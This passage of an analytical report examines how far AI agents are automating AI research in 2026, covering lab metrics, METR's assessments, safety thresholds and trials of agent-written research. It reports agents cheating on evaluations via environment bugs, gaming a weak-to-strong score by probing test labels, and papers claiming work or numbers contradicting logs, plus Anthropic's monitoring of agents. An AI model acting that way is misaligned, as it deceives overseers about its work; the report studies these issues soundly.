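and nobody builds a released model twice to measure the second term. Recursive's four months may be impressively fast for a small team, but other teams had different data, budgets and starting points. AlphaEvolve comes closest to a proper comparison, since Google could run the old and new heuristics on the same matrices. Even that comparison is with the heuristic engineers had already written, and they might have improved it too if they had spent more time on it.

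Companies also choose which results to announce. Suppose a laboratory tries agents on 40 parts of its pipeline and gets a useful result in four. An announcement about those four results can be accurate and still give the impression that agents improve everything they work on. None of the four companies has published a full list of what its agents tried and how often they failed. All of them also have a commercial interest in reporting success. Recursive, for example, raised $650 million, according to Infobae, on the promise of AI that improves itself.

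Anyone can download Flint's weights and test how well it codes, but testing the finished model can't show whether a person or an agent chose the number of experts. To find out, outsiders would need the experiment logs, including the proposals that people rejected or rewrote.

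## What the laboratories measure in their own research

The laboratories hold the logs that could show who did what in developing a released model. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures drawn from their internal records. The companies count agents, code and experiments, rate how much of each task AI does, and estimate how quickly their models are improving. According to CSET, public evidence of this kind depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The main exception is a review by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn but couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most useful.

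### Agent workdays and the automated intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

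The figure that drew the most attention, which Fortune (2026) also picked out, is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so

ratio = (total agent hours / 8) / human workdays

A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours reaches 3.1 hours of agent runtime per hour of human labour that day. Before June, total agent runtime was still below total human labour.

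The ratio measures effort, not results. An hour of an agent's work counts as an eighth of a workday, whether a person would have needed ten minutes or a full day to do the same task. The average probably doesn't describe a typical researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

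The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period. With more GPU hours each, experimenters can run more experiments even if agents contribute nothing.

Compute seems to matter a lot in AI research. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments because it had early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, so GPUs were probably scarcer than code or ideas for small experiments.

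OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, measured by the estimated time a person would need. But over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks that OpenAI's intern can take on.

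These claims are compatible because the definition of an intern allows human direction and sets no limit on it. An agent that works alone for three days would qualify, and so might one that a researcher has to correct every hour. The post also sets no minimum success rate for an intern. The reported success rates cover only work that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably delegate more of what they expect to go well.

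Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence is more convincing than some of the more dramatic evidence, because researchers have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help just to improve the company's statistics. Agents probably do handle a good deal of this troubleshooting.

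### Why a share of tokens doesn't show who decides

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's taxonomy. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning still made up a very small share of the tokens.

People may well make nearly all the decisions, but the share of tokens that agents spend on planning is poor evidence of that, because a decision takes few words. Suppose an agent writes a 500-token plan and then 99,500 tokens of code to carry it out. Planning makes up 0.5% of its output, though the agent made every choice. If a researcher had written the plan instead, the agent would have made none of the choices, yet its planning share would be only half a percentage point lower, at zero.

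The measure also counts only what agents write, so it leaves out people's decisions. Agents make many decisions while they code, such as which baseline to compare with or when to abandon a failing run, and a classifier would probably put those tokens under "build" or "run".

A more useful record would list each choice of research direction, who proposed it, and whether a person changed or rejected it. OpenAI says that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Unlike the token share, this statement directly addresses who chooses the direction of research, but it is only the company's own account.

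### Anthropic's code share and training-code task

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share can rise because engineers have Claude write code that nobody would have written before. If engineers used to write 100 units of code, still write 100, and have Claude write another 400, Claude's share is 80%, though it has taken over none of their old work. A change also counts as entirely Claude's even if an engineer specified it in detail and sent it back twice for revision.

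The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. People therefore still review much of that code.

In a second measurement, which uses a fixed task, Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make the code run as fast as they can. The average speed-up was about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

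This is better evidence of improvement than the code share, because the task stays the same and there is a human reference point. But that reference point is a 4-fold speedup, and a person with several weeks might get much further. The starting code was also quite slow, since it could be made to run 52 times faster. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs, so there is far less speed left to gain there. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's new kernel heuristic cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

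Both measurements cover engineering, because people set the goal. Anthropic has separately tested whether Claude can carry out an open-ended study and choose a sensible next step, which is closer to research.

### How Anthropic rates its own automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and development tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, labelled AL0 to AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the main results for August 2026, from which the share for AL3 can be calculated by subtraction.

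| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People do or drive the work, with varying help from AI | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None in any measured area |

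In February, the share at AL4 was below 1%.

"Leads" is a poor word for AL4, because someone who leads a project usually chooses its direction, but at AL4 a person has already decided what needs doing and written the prompt. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that only at AL5 would the system identify the problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. The 26% is therefore the share of work in which Claude needs little help to carry out a person's request.

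Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, and used its own models to rate the work. In general terms, a share of this kind is

share at AL4 or above = Σᵢ wᵢ[aᵢ ≥ 4] / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here aᵢ is the level of task i, wᵢ is its weight, and the bracket is 1 if the task reaches AL4 and 0 otherwise. The weights matter a great deal because fixing a broken data loader and choosing the design of the next large training run both count as tasks, but a bad design choice could waste months. Written records may also miss important decisions that people make in conversation.

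Using Claude to rate Claude's work is a weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of standard methods. But if Claude's ratings were consistently too generous, the February figure would be inflated too, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as generous rating.

The rise could still exaggerate how much changed. If most tasks are just below the threshold for AL4, a modest improvement in the models would move many of them to AL4 at once. Almost two-thirds of the work is at AL3, so the share at AL4 could jump again without the models gaining any new kind of ability.

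AL4 also assumes human supervision, which gets harder as the number of agents grows. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. This monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, not bad research. Researchers also read their own agents' results, but people can look closely at only a small part of what the agents do.

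### OpenAI's RSI Index

Fixed tests avoid the problem that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI combines several into an "RSI Index". The Decoder describes the index's tasks as debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments, and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, scored 57.9% on the index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%.

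OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes five self-improvement evaluations that closely match this description, though its self-improvement section gives no aggregate score.

| Evaluation | Task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Solve 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours to days | Problems solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed |
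| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality on one GPU | Share of the training time removed |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small base model in five hours | Share of the gap to the official model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems, such as Kaggle competitions | Rank among strong solutions |

It isn't clear how OpenAI weights the parts of the index. If it were a plain average of these five, a gain of 16.2 points could mean 16.2 on each evaluation, or 81 on one and nothing on the rest. Outsiders also can't run the debugging or kernel tasks.

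The scales make an average harder still to interpret. In NanoGPT, an agent that cuts the training time from t₀ to t scores

(t₀ − t) / t₀

with negative results counted as zero. Training twice as fast scores 0.5, and four times as fast scores 0.75. The best human solution scores about 0.72, which is 3.6 times as fast. On this scale, the rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in Anthropic's task would be a rise from 0.67 to 0.98. Averaging such a number with a rank among Kaggle solutions gives a result with no natural unit, so 57.9% certainly doesn't mean that Sol can do 57.9% of AI research.

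OpenAI reports that Sol improved meaningfully at debugging but still solves only some of the difficult problems. It also cautions that results on NanoGPT don't show that a model can design and operate a frontier training run. In post-training, OpenAI says, the models often fall back on a narrow set of strategies, much as Lim and colleagues found with older models. With more reasoning effort, the models sometimes fit their work too closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision.

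In the most interesting example, which is not one of the five tests, Sol autonomously post-trained Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, from a fairly underspecified prompt, according to The Decoder. Unlike the base models in PostTrainBench, Luna belongs to OpenAI's own product line. However, Sol was still only post-training a smaller model, not building its own successor.

Outside readers have been more sceptical. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the debugging results, but an aggregate score can rise because of gains in kernels and training speed while scores on harder research tasks barely improve.

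When METR tested Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated unusually often, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. From other evidence, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D work, and did not enable fully automated AI research and development.

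### Whether Anthropic's models improve faster

More agents and higher test scores don't necessarily make a laboratory's models improve faster. To check this, Anthropic tracks a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Acceleration is then the ratio of two rates of growth:

r = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before)

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data for 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's estimate of r as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice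 as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress. METR saw signs, however, that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

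Anthropic was more cautious in its documents. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls the card's estimate as a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Anthropic put the figure at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

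METR's results and the Opus 5.5 card disagree less than it first seems. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then on a simple additive reading the pace with AI's contribution alone is

1 + 0.8(r − 1)

times the old one. With r = 1.9, this is 1.72, so the central estimate is still below an AI-attributable doubling. With METR's wider range, it could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. The evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic has passed the line, or that it is well short of it.

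The ratio of 1.9 may be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress may be faster there than in work that is harder to grade. METR also notes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. But the ratio averages over the whole year after October 2025, so it would understate the current pace if progress sped up during that year.

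Survey estimates are far larger. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

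### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that defines levels of AI capability at which they expect to need stronger precautions. All three frameworks cover the ability to do AI research.

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
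| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research: either a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Full automation or dramatic acceleration of research, with a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the pace of progress as a test |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates |
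| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost |

As of early November 2026, none of the three companies is known to have declared that a model had reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI placed all the GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement, and in August it did the same for two more models. OpenAI also warned that month that Astra might be Critical, but for cybersecurity.

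OpenAI's position leaves a narrow gap between an automated intern and a mid-career engineer. OpenAI could defend the distinction because an intern needs more direction, but the finding about interventions shows how much the classification depends on where one sets the boundary. Researchers who each run several agents all day may already get more from them than from one human assistant, even if no agent is as capable as that assistant.

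The dispute about Anthropic is sharper. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands.

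This was METR's second objection of the year. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that the report's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

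Words such as "dramatic" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for interpretation, and each company judges whether its own work meets them. A threshold based on the pace of progress also gives warning only after the faster progress has happened, because it takes months to measure whether progress has doubled and whether the doubling is sustained.

### Architecture in the published figures

None of these figures separates work on architecture from other work. OpenAI reports token shares by research phase, so code for a new attention mechanism and code for a data filter both count as "build". Anthropic's published automation levels measure how independently Claude works, not which part of a model it changes, and the code share includes all the code that engineers merge. The benchmark index covers only finished models, which may have improved through better data, post-training, architecture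 or all of these.

The published numbers don't rule out that agents made a major architectural discovery inside one of these companies in 2026. McCandlish's statement is some indirect evidence against it, since he summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But Anthropic redacted the details of what is driving the speed-up, so outsiders can't tell which contributions METR meant.

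A laboratory could fill much of this gap by counting the changes accepted into its main training run, sorted by part of the model and by whether a person or an agent first proposed them. These counts would not reveal any designs.

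## Trials of open-ended AI research

Researchers can test how well an agent pursues a research question on its own by giving it a question and judging the work it produces. The laboratories' figures don't show this. In some trials the agent also has a score to raise, as in the post-training benchmarks. Agents have done much worse in trials where they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

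### A machine-written paper in peer review

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, produces whole machine-learning papers automatically. Given a broad subject, it proposes ideas, drops those too close to existing papers, codes and runs the experiments, and writes up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

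The result shows that a system can write a coherent paper without anyone editing it, but the bar was low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each decision were independent, three ordinary submissions would include at least one acceptance with probability

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97

People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues' own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

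### Shadow evaluations

Peer review is also a noisy measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, another leading conference, reviewed the same papers. The results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

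Kirgis and colleagues therefore designed what they call a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then review the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights.
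- The TabPFN question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data makes such a model less accurate, but stays silent when the data has changed harmlessly. It had to work before anyone knew the correct answers for the new data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had $3,000 of API credit, separate credit for GPUs and full web access. It had six days, including a one-day extension, and could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

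The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fetched reviews by email and typeset complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People had to step in only to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

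Both papers nevertheless got clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried another. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model can't improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every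 signal would fail.

The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over.

### How far two rejections go

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They had also answered the same questions by their own methods, so they may have undervalued a different approach. The graders are also co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. But the papers' faults seem too basic for bias to explain the result. Both exceeded the page limit, and the Personas paper had no figures in its main text.

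The Personas agent used just over a third of its API credit, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Kirgis and colleagues infer that more time or money wouldn't have helped, since the reviewers objected to which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. But the agents might have done better in a harness that made them keep working.

The robustness run partly tests this. The team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for testing its best one at scale or for writing. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with real changes on which to test its alarm, but it still made no new contribution. Keeping an agent running therefore isn't enough to produce one, at least with these models. Stronger models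 have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic restricts the model's help with frontier AI research.

The study doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, since these agents had almost no human direction. A researcher who read the first failed experiments could have told the agent to use better data.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

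Anthropic's best-known trial also gave agents an open question, but with a score attached. The question comes from AI safety. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are, and researchers study this with a weak model in the place of the people. The weak model labels some training data, with mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the strong model would end up as good as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

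PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and c is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small Qwen models and the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

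The agents came up with their own methods. One, which they called Overlap Density, compares each example's label with the labels of examples that have similar internal representations in the strong model. If they match, the label is probably right. The method trains on the half of the data that ranks best on this and related measures. It scored 0.75.

However, besides supplying the question and the score, people chose the models and datasets, provided code for the existing methods, and gave each agent a different rough direction, such as reweighting the data. These few vague suggestions made a large difference. In a run without them, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that run reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7.

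The comparison with people is also lopsided. The two researchers only tuned known methods, and 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting the test data. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing their answer to a single test question and seeing whether the PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, and Wen and colleagues admit they predicted none of them.

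Results on new data are more reliable for this reason. The researchers applied the two best methods to checking solutions in maths and programming, and could adjust the settings but not the methods.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | | 0.75 | Below 0 |

A PGR below 0 means the strong model did worse than its weak teacher. The best method generalized well, but much less so to programming.

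The team tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

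### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August, Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each problem to a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods for small open models but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

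On each benchmark, the researchers scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary mean is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore had to improve the score on every benchmark, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting just one.

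The gains were fairly general. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they usually did better in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. Like the agents on PostTrainBench, each team tended to settle on one familiar method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

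Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't test or revise them, which put them at a disadvantage under the scoring rules. An idea that helps on three benchmarks but fails on the fourth scores zero, and only the agents could see such a failure and fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

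The agents also had far more attempts, with roughly 150 scored methods per problem compared with about four human ideas. If both groups' ideas were equally good on average and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four about 1.0. The agents would win comfortably without having better ideas. Being able to test 150 ideas is still a real advantage, and Chen and colleagues present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

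Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems right on these tasks, though agents in both groups had read the same literature survey and could abandon the human idea after a fair trial. The starting point apparently matters little once a score guides the search. It mattered more in the weak-to-strong study, where the agents used an older model and had no shared survey.

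A smaller experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the same audit seems to have guided the search, and it covers behaviours that people had already identified.

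### Whether a model picks a better next step

Choosing what to try next is a smaller part of research than answering a whole question, and it is easier to measure. Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave models the work up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the rest of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5 51% of the time and the step from Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, 64% of the time.

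These figures make the models look better than they are because all 129 moments were human mistakes. If a model and the researcher each chose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would choose well at about 80% of the moments when the researcher didn't, and so win about 80% of these comparisons. A win rate of 64% is therefore compatible with a model that is worse than the researcher. The real moments were probably harder than average for anyone, which would lower the win rate expected of an equally good model.

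Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share d of all decisions are mistakes like those in the first set, and the rest are like those in the second, Mythos Preview would win

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of the time. This passes 50% only if d is above 68%, and few researchers go wrong that often. The calculation is rough, since many decisions are neither mistakes nor especially strong, and the 20% isn't specific to Mythos Preview.

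The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. Anthropic reasonably calls it an early signal of improving judgement, but these are decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen.

### What a score makes possible

The agents succeeded when they had a score and mostly failed otherwise, largely because a score let them make many attempts. When a test takes half an hour, an agent can try 150 methods and succeed even if most of them are bad. Anthropic argues that the volume of attempts might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

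Kirgis and colleagues' agents could request AI reviews, which gave them a kind of score. But each review required a whole draft, and the agents' own reviewer gave nearly every draft some form of rejection. An agent can't tell from a string of rejections which of two directions is better. A score is useful for this kind of search only if it is quick to obtain and distinguishes between mediocre attempts.

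In the TabPFN paper, the agent also built an alarm that beat two published methods on artificial data. On data with real changes, its accuracy measure fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent would have won a contest scored on the artificial data, but the reviewer could ask whether that was the right test, and he rejected the paper partly for that reason.

The two kinds of trial also set different standards, which exaggerates the contrast. An agent in a scored trial only has to beat a baseline, while an agent in an unscored trial has to write a paper good enough for a top conference, a standard most human submissions also fail to meet. None of these studies gave agents the same question with and without a score, though RSI-Env's three settings would allow something close to that.

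A newer benchmark shows that agents don't always succeed when they are given clear criteria. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished research directions that follow on from the scientists' own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. About half of the directions were exploratory, and the rest mostly asked for a better result on some measure. The scientists listed the conditions for a good follow-up paper, and the agents saw all of them. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition.

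Most of them, 114, failed on integrity, often because the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that a paper has to pass every item that counts towards the integrity check, so one wrong number can make it fail. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the check on 11 of 15 papers, though it also graded the papers. The agents had no time limit, yet they spent an average of only about 14 hours on each paper. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also stopped long before they had to.

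Agents have even more freedom when they also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two outside AI models reviewed five papers produced this way. They rated correctness highly but novelty and generality low, and 19 of the 20 reviews included the criticism that the study's design partly gave away its main answer. AI reviews are weak evidence of quality, but the low generality ratings fit an observation by David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, that the agent's hypotheses in that trial became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

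Doing more research can't make up for poor judgement when people struggle to check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on such tasks both agents and people can miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong answer. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents gamed even a well-defined score, and the company concluded that people will need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

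## Whether automated engineering speeds up AI progress

Agents do well on research tasks that can be scored quickly and informatively, and much of AI engineering consists of such tasks. A laboratory that hands this work to agents saves its staff a lot of time, but its models may not improve much faster, because people still do the rest of the work, good ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes compute.

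### The work that remains

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a system, gives a first estimate. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose engineering takes 80 days of a 100-day project and agents do it ten times faster. The engineering now takes 8 days and everything else still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if agents did the engineering instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

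Here p is a share of time, which is hard to estimate from the laboratories' figures. For example, Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but writing code takes up only part of its researchers' time.

The law also assumes that a project needs each kind of work in fixed amounts. In practice, researchers can adapt. When experiments become easy to code, they can run ten rough ones instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as one kind of work replaces another more easily. If people divide their time in the best way and σ is below 1, the most that infinitely fast agents can achieve is

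(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With p = 0.8, the limit is 5 when σ is 0, as in Amdahl's law, but 25 when σ is 0.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that σ is between 0 and 1 for research tasks, so the speedup is limited at any given level of automation, but the limit could be well above Amdahl's.

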